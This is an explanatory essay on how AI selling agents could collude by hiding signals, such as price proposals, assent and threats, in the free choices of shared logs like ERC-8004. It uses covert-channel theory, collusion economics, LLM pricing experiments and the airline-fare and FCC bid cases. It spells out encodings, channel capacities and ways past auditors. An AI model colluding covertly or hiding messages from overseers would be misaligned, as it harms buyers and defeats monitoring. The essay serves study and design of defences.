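# Covert signaling by AI agents through the permitted fields of shared logs

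## What a shared log records and how an entry can carry a second message

A shared log records what each participating agent has done, and all of the agents can read it. The agents here are AI programs, usually built around a large language model, that plan a task, act on it through software tools, observe the result and continue. Companies have started to let their agents trade with those of other companies. A log of past prices, deliveries and conduct helps a buying agent find sellers that deliver what they offer, but it also lets sellers read their rivals' entries. When the rules allow two correct ways of writing an entry, a seller can use the choice between them to send its rivals a second message, such as a price to move to, a threat or a mark of identity.

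### Who writes such logs and who reads them

One log of this kind is already in public use. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly and none can rewrite alone. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it so that agents from different companies could find and choose one another without already trusting each other. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. By mid-May, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback entries on Ethereum and two other blockchains. Customers write the feedback entries, an agent's owner may not write entries about that agent, and anyone may read them.

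Designs differ in who writes the log. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), when one organization's agent sends a request to another organization, the receiving organization logs each action it allows. Each entry has five fields, or slots: the agent, the model behind it, the time, the tool, and a hash of what the agent passed to the tool. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if any character of the data changes.

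Honest agents have a reason to want a log. Without knowing a seller's past, a buyer cannot tell a punctual seller from an unreliable one, so the punctual seller earns nothing by being punctual. Once buyers choose by the record, a seller that misses a delivery loses future sales. Some buyers may rely on the record very heavily. *AgentValve* (2026) warns of buying agents that turn a reputation score directly into a payment decision, with no limit on the sum at risk.

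People who oversee agents also want logs, and they tend to want long entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, and that whoever runs the coordinating layer keep the trail coherent across organizations. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* limits entries to its five fields, on the grounds that an auditor can act on those. A longer entry gives the auditor more information, but it usually also gives the agent writing it more choices about what to write, and those choices can carry a second message.

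### Three sellers and one late delivery

In a hypothetical market, three selling agents, A, B and C, belong to rival firms and sell pallets of copier paper to many buyers. After each delivery, the seller adds one entry to a log that all the buyers and sellers can read.

| Field | An entry by seller A |
|---|---|
| Seller | A |
| Time of posting | March 3, 14:03:27 |
| Item | Copier paper, standard pallet |
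| Price per pallet | $412.60 |
| Quantity | 6 |
| Delivery outcome | One day late |
| Reason code | 4 (weather) |
| Optional remark | Blank |
| Document hash | Fingerprint of the delivery note |
| Signature | A's digital signature over the entry |

Suppose a storm closed the main road, and the carrier had no second route and delivered the paper a day late. The log's rules require one reason code, but code 4, "weather", and code 7, "carrier delay", are both true. This is a free choice, meaning a choice among entries that are all valid and equally true of the event recorded.

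Now suppose the three sellers all understand code 4 to mean "keep the present price" and code 7 to mean "go up on Monday". Such a shared mapping from entries to meanings is a signaling convention, which sellers may agree on outright or learn by watching one another. When A posts code 7, a buyer correctly learns that the paper came late because of the carrier, and an auditor who telephones the carrier gets the same answer. B and C also read the entry as "go up on Monday". This second message is a covert signal, meaning a message sent through a free choice and intended for readers who know its meaning.

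ERC-8004 allows this kind of free choice. A rating there consists of a whole number and a count of decimal places, which tells readers what power of ten to divide by. A rating of 90 can therefore be written as 90 with no decimals, 900 with one, 9,000 with two, and so on up to the limit of eighteen. All nineteen ways to write the rating count as 90 in the agent's average. A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification instead used a whole number from 0 to 100, which allows only one way to write each rating. Both versions also let the reviewer add two tags of its choice. Xiong and colleagues say the fields were deliberately left open because developers wanted one registry that could hold star ratings, response times and revenues. Their study looked for fake reviews, not signals, so it does not show whether anyone has used the equivalent forms of a rating to communicate.

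### Leaks through permitted outputs

Computer security researchers have studied this kind of leak for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He listed several ways this could happen. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later. It could vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. Or it could encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to get a copy.

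Lampson sorted these leaks into three classes. Storage is anything that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He kept the name "covert channels" for those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. An entry in a shared log is closest to the bill, because everyone expects the seller to write it and the rivals to read it. The problem is any additional information it carries. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The one he proposed was to let the customer determine the bill from prices that the vendor had published in advance. The equivalent for a log is an entry that the seller does not write.

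The terms have changed since then. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for trusted computer systems, defined a covert channel as any channel through which a process can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one process writes something, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its own use of the system so that another notices a change in response time. A seller that signals by picking code 7 over code 4 uses a storage channel, while one that signals by waiting until a quarter past the hour to post uses a timing channel. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent design for agent systems, still lists such channels among the threats, including call frequency, output size and timing differences.

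Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, kept the distinction between storage and timing channels for consistency with the official criteria, but noted that in theory the two are not fundamentally different. In a shared log, the distinction nearly disappears. Inside a computer, a delay may leave no trace, so a receiver has to watch for it as it happens. A log keeps the time of each post, so B can read A's timing a week later as easily as it reads the reason code.

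The 1985 definition depends on policy, so, as Gligor pointed out, the same flow of information may be covert under one policy and authorized under another. If a log's only rule is that entries must be true and complete, seller A breaks no rule when it posts code 7. To object to the signal, a designer needs a rule about what the entries are for. Such a rule is harder to establish when the participants answer to different firms. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this setting federated governance, where several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules and none of them can control the whole alone. They list hidden coordination between agents that evade monitoring as one of their concerns.

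### The prisoners' problem

Lampson discussed the bill in only a short paragraph. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories treated messages hidden inside permitted traffic as a separate problem. In his example, two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through guards who work for the warden. The warden reads every letter and passes on only those that look harmless. He allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms as long as they can verify who wrote each letter, and they have to hide their escape plans in letters that look harmless. Simmons called this hidden path a subliminal channel.

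The problem arose from plans to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The country hosting the monitoring equipment would want to read the reports the equipment sent home, to be certain that they contained only the agreed data. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, used a one-bit example to explain how that inspection could fail. The sender has two secret keys for encrypting a report. They produce different ciphertexts, but the host's key decrypts both to the same correct report. The sender uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds the report it expected and concludes that the message conceals nothing, which, as Simmons remarked, is technically true. The choice of ciphertext carries the bit. The two reason codes for one late delivery work the same way.

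Simmons then examined digital signatures, like the one in the last field of the example log. In the schemes he studied, a message has an enormous number of valid signatures because the signer draws a random number each time. A signer who chooses that number instead can hide as much information in the signature as the open message contains. Another cryptographer broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but that did not change the general point that a writer can have a free choice even in a field meant to prove who wrote the entry.

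Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* distinguishes information hiding from the older problem of covert channels. A covert channel in the strict sense connects two processes that are not allowed to communicate at all. In information hiding, the two parties are allowed to communicate, but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide forbidden content in legitimate messages. Trading agents with a shared log are in the second situation. An operator cannot simply cut the connection between them, because the log exists to provide it.

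### Bits

The usual measure for what a free choice can carry comes from Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948. If a sender picks one of *n* equally likely messages, the amount of information is the logarithm of *n*. With base 2 the unit is the bit:

information in bits = log₂ *n*

A choice between two possibilities can carry 1 bit, a choice among four can carry 2, and a freely chosen decimal digit can carry about 3.3. Choosing among the nineteen spellings of an ERC-8004 rating can carry about 4.2 bits. When choices are independent, their possibilities multiply and their bits add. The number of bits doesn't depend on what the choice means. One bit may stand for "yes", "raise the price" or "this is seller A", depending on the convention.

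For a log, *n* is the number of choices that the event leaves open and that a reader can tell apart. A free choice among sixteen reason codes carries 4 bits. If only two of the codes are true of a late delivery, a seller that reports accurately can send 1 bit, and if only one is true, it can send none. If the operator publishes times only to the minute, the seller's choice of seconds carries no information to readers. Capacity is the most information, in bits per entry or per unit of time, that a free choice can carry reliably. The ten fields of the example log together offer far more than the single bit in the reason code.

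Low-capacity covert channels deserve more attention here than the older security literature gave them. The Department of Defense considered a channel's capacity high above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of a computer terminal at the time, and acceptable in most settings below 1 bit per second. Millen objected that a valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second. A seller needs only one bit to answer a proposal to raise prices, and a seller that hides one bit in each hourly log entry is signaling at a rate thousands of times below the "acceptable" limit.

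### False entries and visible prices

A covert signal is easy to confuse with a false entry. If A delivers a day late and logs the delivery as on time, the entry misleads readers, and the buyer's receipt can expose it. This problem is common in public logs. Xiong and colleagues found that about 99% or more of ERC-8004 feedback on each of the three blockchains had neither a proof of payment nor a link to any task. They also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to groups of accounts under common control. Requiring evidence for each entry is the natural remedy for false entries, but it would not stop A from signaling with code 7, which A could post with the carrier's own paperwork attached.

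Rivals can respond to a visible price without any convention. If A raises its price from $412.60 to $430, B may raise its own because A's higher price changes what B can profitably charge. B would react the same way if it had read the figure in a newspaper. A price and a code differ in whether another entry would be equally true. When code 4 replaces an equally true code 7, a rival that knows of no convention has no reason to behave differently. A price of $430 has no equally true replacement, since the seller either charged it or did not.

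The cents in a logged price are a borderline case. The entry has to report the price the seller charged, but a seller that cares little about eight cents can choose a price whose last digits mean something to rivals. The entry is still accurate, so prices can carry messages even after a designer has prevented every other field from doing so.

### Tamper-evidence preserves the signal

Much of the work on logs for AI agents aims at making them tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter or remove an entry without others noticing. *Right to History* (2026) applies a well-tested technique to the actions of agents. The log combines the hashes of its entries into a tree. A short proof can then show that a given entry is in the log, and another can show that the log has not split into different versions for different readers. The paper cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events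 needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. Signatures also prevent an agent from later denying its entry, provided nobody has stolen the signing key.

These guarantees apply only after an author has written an entry, and the author makes the free choice before then. Once seller A picks code 7, signs the entry and posts it, the log protects the code in the same way as the price. B can be sure of reading exactly what A wrote, which makes the channel noiseless in Gligor's terms. B can also be sure that C sees the same entry and that no impostor posted it. Simmons's prisoners had to insist on authentication because the warden might forge their letters, but the log's operator provides it to colluding sellers as part of the service.

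Permanence does help an inspector in one respect, because a seller cannot quietly withdraw a revealing entry once an investigation begins. In ERC-8004, for instance, revoking feedback flags it but does not delete it. The inspector therefore has the same complete sequence of entries that the rivals had and can compare it with the prices that followed.

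## What colluding sellers need to tell each other

The harm a covert signal can do depends on what the sellers still need to agree on. Economists study this with a repeated pricing game, in which the same few sellers set prices again and again and see what their rivals charged. They can use the game to work out the conditions under which high prices will last, but not which prices the sellers will choose or when they will start charging them. Sellers therefore have a reason to send messages about those two points.

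### When high prices can last

Suppose the three paper sellers, A, B and C, each set a price once a week. If they keep prices above the competitive level by mutual expectation, without an express agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Each seller is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers for a week. The restraint on it is punishment, a price cut or hostile bid aimed at a rival that broke the pattern. In the simplest version, known as the grim trigger, every seller keeps its price high until somebody undercuts, and then all of them compete forever. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this version to model AI sellers. It needs four symbols:

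- πC is a seller's weekly profit when all of them charge the collusive price.
- πD is its profit in a week when it undercuts and the others do not.
- πN is its profit when all of them compete. The N is for Nash equilibrium, a set of prices from which no seller gains by moving alone.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one dollar of profit next week. It lies between 0 and 1.

A seller that keeps to the high price earns πC every week. A seller that undercuts earns πD once and πN from then on. In today's money, the two choices are worth:

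keeping the price: πC + δπC + δ²πC + … = πC / (1 − δ)

undercutting: πD + δπN + δ²πN + … = πD + δπN / (1 − δ)

Collusion holds if keeping the price is worth at least as much as undercutting, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

Suppose πC is 10, πD is 16 and πN is 6, in thousands of dollars. The condition is then δ ≥ (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 0.6. At δ = 0.6, keeping the high price and undercutting are both worth 25. At 0.9, keeping the price is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 70, so the high price lasts. At 0.5, keeping the price is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 22, so each seller does better by undercutting.

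*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, calculates the threshold for sustaining collusion in a market where sellers offer the same good at the same unit cost and competition drives profit to zero. Two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 1/2, and *n* sellers need at least 1 − 1/*n*, so three need 2/3. The threshold rises because each additional seller shrinks every seller's share of the collusive profit and leaves each one more customers to take from the others.

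Interest rates alone would rarely stop sellers that reset prices every week from colluding, because at 10% a year, a dollar next week is worth about 99.8 cents today. Collusion depends more on whether the sellers expect to keep meeting in the same market and on how soon rivals learn of a price cut, which is partly determined by how quickly the log publishes it.

Permanent punishment is also harsher than these sellers need. Under the condition given in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), a temporary punishment is enough if the gain from cheating does not exceed the discounted profit the cheater loses during the punishment. In the example, cheating gains a seller 6 and each week of competition costs it 4. With δ at 0.9, one week of punishment costs the cheater 3.6 after discounting and two weeks cost 6.84, so two weeks are enough.

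In practice, how far a seller is above the threshold affects how stable collusion is, although in theory it should only matter that the seller is above it. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, ran two versions of a pricing game for two sellers, both with thresholds below the actual discount factor. Participants broke collusion significantly more often in the version with the higher threshold.

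### What the condition leaves open

With δ at 0.9, the paper sellers might be able to sustain $430 a pallet, $450, or many prices in between. They could also keep competing, since charging the competitive price is always an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues say that economic theory identifies the possible equilibria but does not predict which one an industry will reach.

The sellers all have to make the same choice. If A charges $450 while B and C charge $430, A loses its customers. If A raises its price a week before the others, it loses a week's sales. The sellers may also need to divide the market, for instance by leaving hospitals to A and schools to B, and the condition does not determine that division either.

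A seller can propose a new price by simply charging it and waiting for the others to follow, but it pays for the proposal in lost sales. A covert signal in a reason code costs nothing if the rivals ignore it. The sellers would have uses for six kinds of message:

| Message | What it specifies in the example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Who I am | One of 3 sellers | 2 |
| A proposed price and date | One of 64 items, 16 price levels and 8 start dates | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 |
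| Assent | Yes or no | 1 |
| A warning | One of 2 rivals and 64 items | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| The reason for a price cut | One of 4 reasons | 2 |
| The end of a punishment | One of 8 dates | 3 |

The proposal is the longest message. There are 64 × 16 × 8 = 8,192 different proposals, so it takes 13 bits to pick one. If the only free choice in the log is between "weather" and "carrier delay", each late delivery carries one bit, and A needs 13 late deliveries to make a proposal.

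The last two messages prevent misunderstandings. If A is selling off water-damaged paper cheaply, it wants B and C to know that it is not cheating. When a punishment ends, all three have to raise their prices together. If B thinks the punishment ends this Monday and C thinks it ends next Monday, B loses a week of customers and C's low price looks like a new attack.

These counts depend on how much the sellers have already settled. If they have agreed to raise every price by 3% on some Monday, a seller needs only one bit to propose doing it this Monday. Dividing the whole market by assigning each of the 64 items to one of three sellers takes about 101 bits, although a simple rule, such as each seller keeping its present customers, would need far fewer.

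Some of these messages need no covert signal. The example log identifies every seller by name and signature, so a covert "who I am" message is useful only in a log that hides names. The log also publishes prices and quantities, which helps the sellers check on one another.

### Price wars without a cheater

Colluding sellers have more trouble checking that their rivals are keeping to the agreement when they cannot see what those rivals do. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce but cannot observe one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

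No firm in this model ever cheats, but price wars still happen because weak demand sometimes pulls the price below the trigger price. The firms know that weak demand was the cause. They start the price war anyway, because if they didn't respond to low prices, each firm would gain by overproducing.

These false alarms are expensive. Suppose that one sets off a punishment among the paper sellers in one week out of ten, that real cheating always sets one off, and that δ is 0.9. Two weeks of punishment are no longer enough to deter cheating, because even an honest seller now expects regular punishments and so has less to lose. The punishment has to last three weeks. The sellers then average ten weeks at a profit of 10 followed by three at 6, or about 9.1 a week. False alarms cost each of them nearly a quarter of what it gains from collusion.

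The sellers also have to agree on a trigger price, the length of the punishment and the outputs to return to. Green and Porter accepted that such an arrangement could arise tacitly, but they thought it was complex enough that it was natural to assume an explicit agreement.

A colluding seller could prevent a price war by explaining a bad week, but a cheater would offer the same explanation. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna describe a solution that requires no verification. In their model, firms see neither their rivals' prices nor their sales. When all the firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together because they depend on the same demand. When one secretly cuts its price, its sales become much less correlated with the others'. The firms tell each other their sales after every period and start a price war if the reports do not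 match. A cheater cannot easily hide its price cut by lying about its sales, because after the cut it can no longer predict what its rivals will report.

Awaya and Krishna identified conditions under which such reports bring profits close to the monopoly level, which no equilibrium without them can do. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, extended the result to a broader class of games in which players cannot observe one another's actions. Spector, in *Cheap Talk, Monitoring and Collusion*, found that when the true figures come out later, the reports may let firms shift market share back after an unexpected swing instead of starting a price war.

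A detailed shared log removes much of this problem for the sellers. Green and Porter noted that their model does not fit an industry with few, publicly announced transactions, or one where firms have accurate, current data on market shares. A log that publishes every seller's prices and quantities comes close to both cases. B can catch A undercutting by reading the price field, without any signal. If the operator blurs or withholds those fields, the sellers have more reason to exchange sales reports by covert signal.

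Experiments with AI sellers give mixed evidence on how much the open data helps them collude. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, repeatedly set prices without sending messages. When both agents were told to value long-run profit, they charged about 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 7% when one of them had less access to its rival's past prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that markets of language-model agents settled at the competitive price even though the agents could see their rivals' prices. Those agents also worked from summaries of past prices, which may explain the result.

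### Announcements and conversation in the laboratory

*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) tested how much sellers need to tell each other when they can easily check each other's behavior. In the experiment, 242 students played sellers of an identical product in fixed groups of two, three or four. After each period, sellers saw the prices, sales and profits of everyone in their group, much as they would in a detailed shared log. The game ran for at least 40 periods, then had an 80% chance of continuing after each one. The competitive price was 54 to 55, and the price that maximized joint profit was 102.

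Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce one price before each period without having to charge it. In the rest, the sellers could chat online for 60 seconds before each period and write almost anything except their names, offers of payment outside the laboratory and bad language. The table gives average market prices in periods 21 to 40, after the students had time to learn. The researchers did not run every combination.

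| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| 2, unequal costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| 3, equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | Not run |
| 4, equal costs | Not run | 59.2 | 93.4 |

The collusion condition does not explain these differences. If sellers with equal costs punish cheating by returning permanently to a price of 54, then under the experiment's costs and demand they can sustain the monopoly price when δ is at least 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. The chance of another period never fell below 0.8, so the condition held for all of these groups. Even so, groups of four came close to the monopoly price with chat but stayed near the competitive price with announcements.

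Announcements helped some pairs a lot and others hardly at all. Of the twelve pairs with equal costs, five settled on identical high prices near 102, and another five stayed near the competitive level apart from some failed attempts to go higher. Because the results varied so much and there were so few groups, the average gain over no communication was not statistically significant. Chat worked far more reliably, with eleven of the twelve equal-cost pairs charging identical prices near the monopoly level by period 27.

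Harrington and colleagues attribute the failure of larger groups to what each seller believes about the others. With two sellers, the one that announces 102 has to convince only one rival. With three, B may believe that A will raise its price but doubt that C believes it. A single announced number does little to settle that doubt, so the list of messages includes assent.

Unequal pairs had a different difficulty, because a fair split between them may require different prices or quantities, but they could announce only a price. In one pair that could chat, the high-cost seller charged 82 and limited its sales to 42 units. The low-cost seller charged 90 and sold the remaining 18, and both earned 1,440 a period. The researchers suggest that announcing quantities as well as prices might have been enough for such pairs. They also note that price announcements seem to have worked among quite unequal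 firms in real markets, so their result may understate what firms can achieve with such announcements.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found that credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages at promoting collusion, and that promises to collude also helped. When the experimenters restricted which messages participants could send, credible threats disappeared, even though participants could still threaten punishment.

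Language models have shown some of the same dependence on messages. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers took part in 30-round auctions where buyers and sellers both name prices. Sellers that could message one another asked for more than the competitive price, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Sellers without messages stopped pricing above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The sellers with messages made less total profit than those without, though they got better at profiting from their higher prices toward the end.

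### Whether a narrow channel is harmless

A designer might leave a one-bit free choice open because sellers can hardly negotiate one bit at a time. The laboratory results give this some support, since three or four students who could send only a number stayed near the competitive price.

However, an announcement chosen from the whole numbers 0 to 150 can carry about 7.2 bits, so each seller could have sent a 13-bit proposal in two periods, and it had at least forty periods. These groups lacked a signaling convention, such as "an announcement of 3 means I agree", which sellers with chat could establish in a sentence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a channel is of little use to strangers without a convention than that a small channel is of little use to anyone.

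Sellers that already share a convention can collude through a very small channel. Suppose seller A posts 40 deliveries a day, two of them late, and gives the reason for each late one as either "weather" or "carrier delay". Each choice carries one bit, so A can send 14 bits in a week of seven delivery days. B and C can each signal agreement through the reason they give for one late delivery.

The profit at stake is the same even when the channel carries very little information. With the earlier figures and δ at 0.9, each seller's future profit is worth 60 under competition and 100 under collusion. If the sellers have settled everything except the starting date, a single bit that means "this Monday" is worth the difference, 40, to each of them.

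Closing the channel entirely would not guarantee competitive prices either, since AI sellers may collude without messages in larger groups than students do. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, three agents without messages priced 36% above the competitive level, four priced 11% above it and five only 3%. By those figures, a covert signal would help sellers most in markets of four or five, where the agents had trouble colluding without one.

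## Proposals and threats in airline fares and spectrum bids

Two American cases from the 1990s show how firms can bargain through the permitted entries of a shared record. In one, the Department of Justice accused eight airlines of negotiating through the database they used to publish fares. In the other, bidders for mobile-phone licenses used the last digits of their bids to give the numbers of other licenses.

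### The airlines' fare database

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected fares from nearly every US airline and sent them to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The eight accused airlines were among its owners.

Each airline sent ATP its changes at least once every working day. A fare had an amount, a code for its name (such as F for first class), a set of rules and a list of permitted routes. The airline could also attach up to two footnotes, which usually held dates. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes the fields that concerned the government:

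| Field | Ordinary purpose | Use that concerned the government |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | First day on which customers can buy the fare | Proposing an increase before anyone has to charge it |
| Last ticket date | Last day on which customers can buy the fare | Proposing to end a discount |
| Footnote designator | A label for a footnote, such as "A" or "32" | Showing which fares belong to one proposal |
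| Fare code | The name of the fare | Linking fares on different routes, or naming the rival a message is for |
| Tag | A label for fares that ATP should process together | A possible substitute for footnote designators |

An airline could choose its footnote designators freely, because it could store the same dates in several footnotes under different designators and use any of them. It could also attach an empty footnote. None of these choices changed the passenger's ticket or its terms.

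Ticket dates differed from other entries because they described plans. An airline had no duty to start or stop selling a fare on the date it had posted, so it could post a date it never meant to keep. The Department calculated that ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time and considered them too unreliable to help customers decide when to buy.

Travel agents received much of the same data but could not easily find patterns in it. Their systems showed one route at a time, usually for a single flight on a given day, and left out the footnote designators. The airlines' software sorted every change on every route into daily reports. A buyer who looks up one seller at a time in a shared log would have much the same difficulty as the travel agents.

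### How an increase spread

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*, filed with the complaint on December 21, 1992, describes a typical negotiation. Carrier A files higher fares on several routes, with a first ticket date two weeks away. It gives the existing fares a matching last ticket date and marks every fare it wants to raise with the same footnote designator. Customers cannot buy the new fares yet, so Carrier A loses no sales while it waits.

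A rival that agrees files the same increases with the same date, while one that wants something else files different amounts, routes or types of fare. An airline may also accept increases it dislikes on some routes in exchange for increases it wants on others. If the airlines have not agreed as the date approaches, they postpone it. A Continental employee wrote that an airline could delay the new fares "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. The increase takes effect once all the significant competitors have filed the same fares with the same date.

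First ticket dates also let each airline show all the others at once that it agreed to a fare increase. This could ease the doubts that Harrington and colleagues blamed for the failure of larger groups in their experiment. An airline could wait until every important rival had filed the same increase, and postpone its own if any had not.

If one airline refused to join a fare increase, the others could cut fares on routes important to it and offer to withdraw the cuts once it joined. The footnote designators and ticket dates showed that these cuts were punishment. Without those markers, other airlines might have mistaken the cuts for cheating and started cutting fares too.

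### American, Delta and the Dallas flights

One exchange, from April 1989, began with a discount that American Airlines offered on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, which were both hubs for American. Delta decided to offer the discount on all of its flights between the two cities because demand for them was low. By the Department's account, the airlines then took these steps:

1. American matched Delta by extending its own discount to all its Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
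2. American also filed the discount in the form it preferred, limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future.
3. At the same time, American filed low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. It gave them the same amounts, footnote designator and last ticket date as its Dallas–Chicago discount.
4. Delta withdrew its discount and filed one limited to two flights.
5. American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date.

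The Department interpreted the third step as an offer to end the Dallas–Atlanta discount if Delta restricted its discount to Chicago. It argued that American's early withdrawal showed the last ticket date was a message to Delta, not information for customers. According to the Department, the exchange raised round-trip fares between Dallas and Chicago by as much as $138 for many travelers.

Most of these steps could have had an ordinary explanation, since airlines often match each other's discounts and cut fares on busy routes. The matching designators and dates are harder to explain that way. The Department also had a note by a Delta pricing employee, who saw the same amounts and footnotes on both routes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". An inspector with only the database would have seen the matching entries but not the note showing how Delta understood them.

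The Department said it had identified more than fifty such agreements, covering hundreds of pairs of cities. Its economic expert estimated that one of them had cost consumers at least $11 million in 29 of the roughly 400 markets it affected.

### The settlement and the airlines' defense

No court tested these allegations at trial. United and USAir settled on the day the Department sued, and their settlement became final on November 1, 1993. ATP and the other six airlines accepted a similar judgment in March 1994, which banned first ticket dates and restricted most of the other signaling devices. The airlines admitted nothing in either settlement.

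American denied the allegations and maintained that its pricing was legal. In a January 1994 letter, its lawyer said the airline was settling to avoid the burden and expense of litigation. He or she also asked about several examples of ordinary pricing decisions that worked much like ticket dates, because American worried that the judgment might prohibit them.

In one example, an airline raises its fares on a Friday and withdraws the increase on Sunday if its rivals have not matched it. In another, a rival sells $101 tickets on one of an airline's important routes. The airline matches that fare, offers $101 tickets on one of the rival's important routes, and withdraws both fares a day later. The rival then withdraws its own.

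The Department answered that the judgment allowed both practices and that it did not currently intend to challenge them. Customers could buy these fares, and an airline that raised its prices on a Friday risked losing sales for at least a day. Airlines could therefore still make proposals and threats, but only through fares that were available for purchase.

### Market numbers in the last digits of a bid

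The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US radio spectrum, saw a similar practice when it auctioned mobile-phone licenses between August 1996 and January 1997. It had divided the country into 493 numbered markets and offered three licenses in each, known as the D, E and F blocks. Bidding ran in rounds, and all 1,479 licenses stayed open until a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, the amount and the time.

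A new bid typically had to be 5% to 15% above the previous high bid. Bidders could bid any whole-dollar amount above the minimum, and bids often ran into the millions, so choosing the last three digits cost them almost nothing. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied how bidders used those digits. In a code bid, the last digits identify something other than the bid's price, such as another license. Three free digits carry about 10 bits, and identifying one of the auction's 493 markets takes only about 8.9, so a single bid could identify any market.

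Two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, wanted the D-block license for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). The table shows their bids in Rochester from round 46 and in two Iowa markets from round 24.

| Round | Rochester, D block (378) | Waterloo, E block (452) | Marshalltown, E block (283) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 46 | US West $568,000 | | |
| 52 | McLeod $689,000 | | |
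| 55 | US West $723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |
| 68 | | AT&T $371,000 | |

McLeod had held the high bid in Waterloo for 35 rounds when US West outbid it in round 59. US West's bid of $313,378 ended in 378, the market number for Rochester. To get Waterloo back, McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before. McLeod bid for Rochester again in round 62, and US West responded with another bid ending in 378, in Marshalltown. McLeod took back Marshalltown but stopped bidding for Rochester, which US West won. US West was punishing McLeod in several other markets at the same time.

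Without the code, McLeod might have thought that US West simply wanted Waterloo. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998) points out that a bidder may enter a new market because its plans have changed, the license looks cheap, or it has to keep bidding somewhere to stay eligible. Adding 378 made it much easier for McLeod to see that the bid was about Rochester.

The bidders did not have to agree on this signaling convention beforehand, because the FCC had already numbered the markets. The sellers in the copier-paper example could do the same if the log numbers its 64 items. Seller A could charge $412.17 for one item to draw its rivals' attention to item 17.

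### Retaliation without a code

Cramton and Schwartz also found retaliating bids, which punish a rival in the same way but do not name a market. In round 160, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for a license in Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast responded in the next round by bidding $1,339,011 in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave raised its bid by $256,000 to take Harrisburg back, and NorthCoast then won Canton. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, so those digits did not refer to either market. NextWave could infer the reason for the Harrisburg bid from its timing and target.

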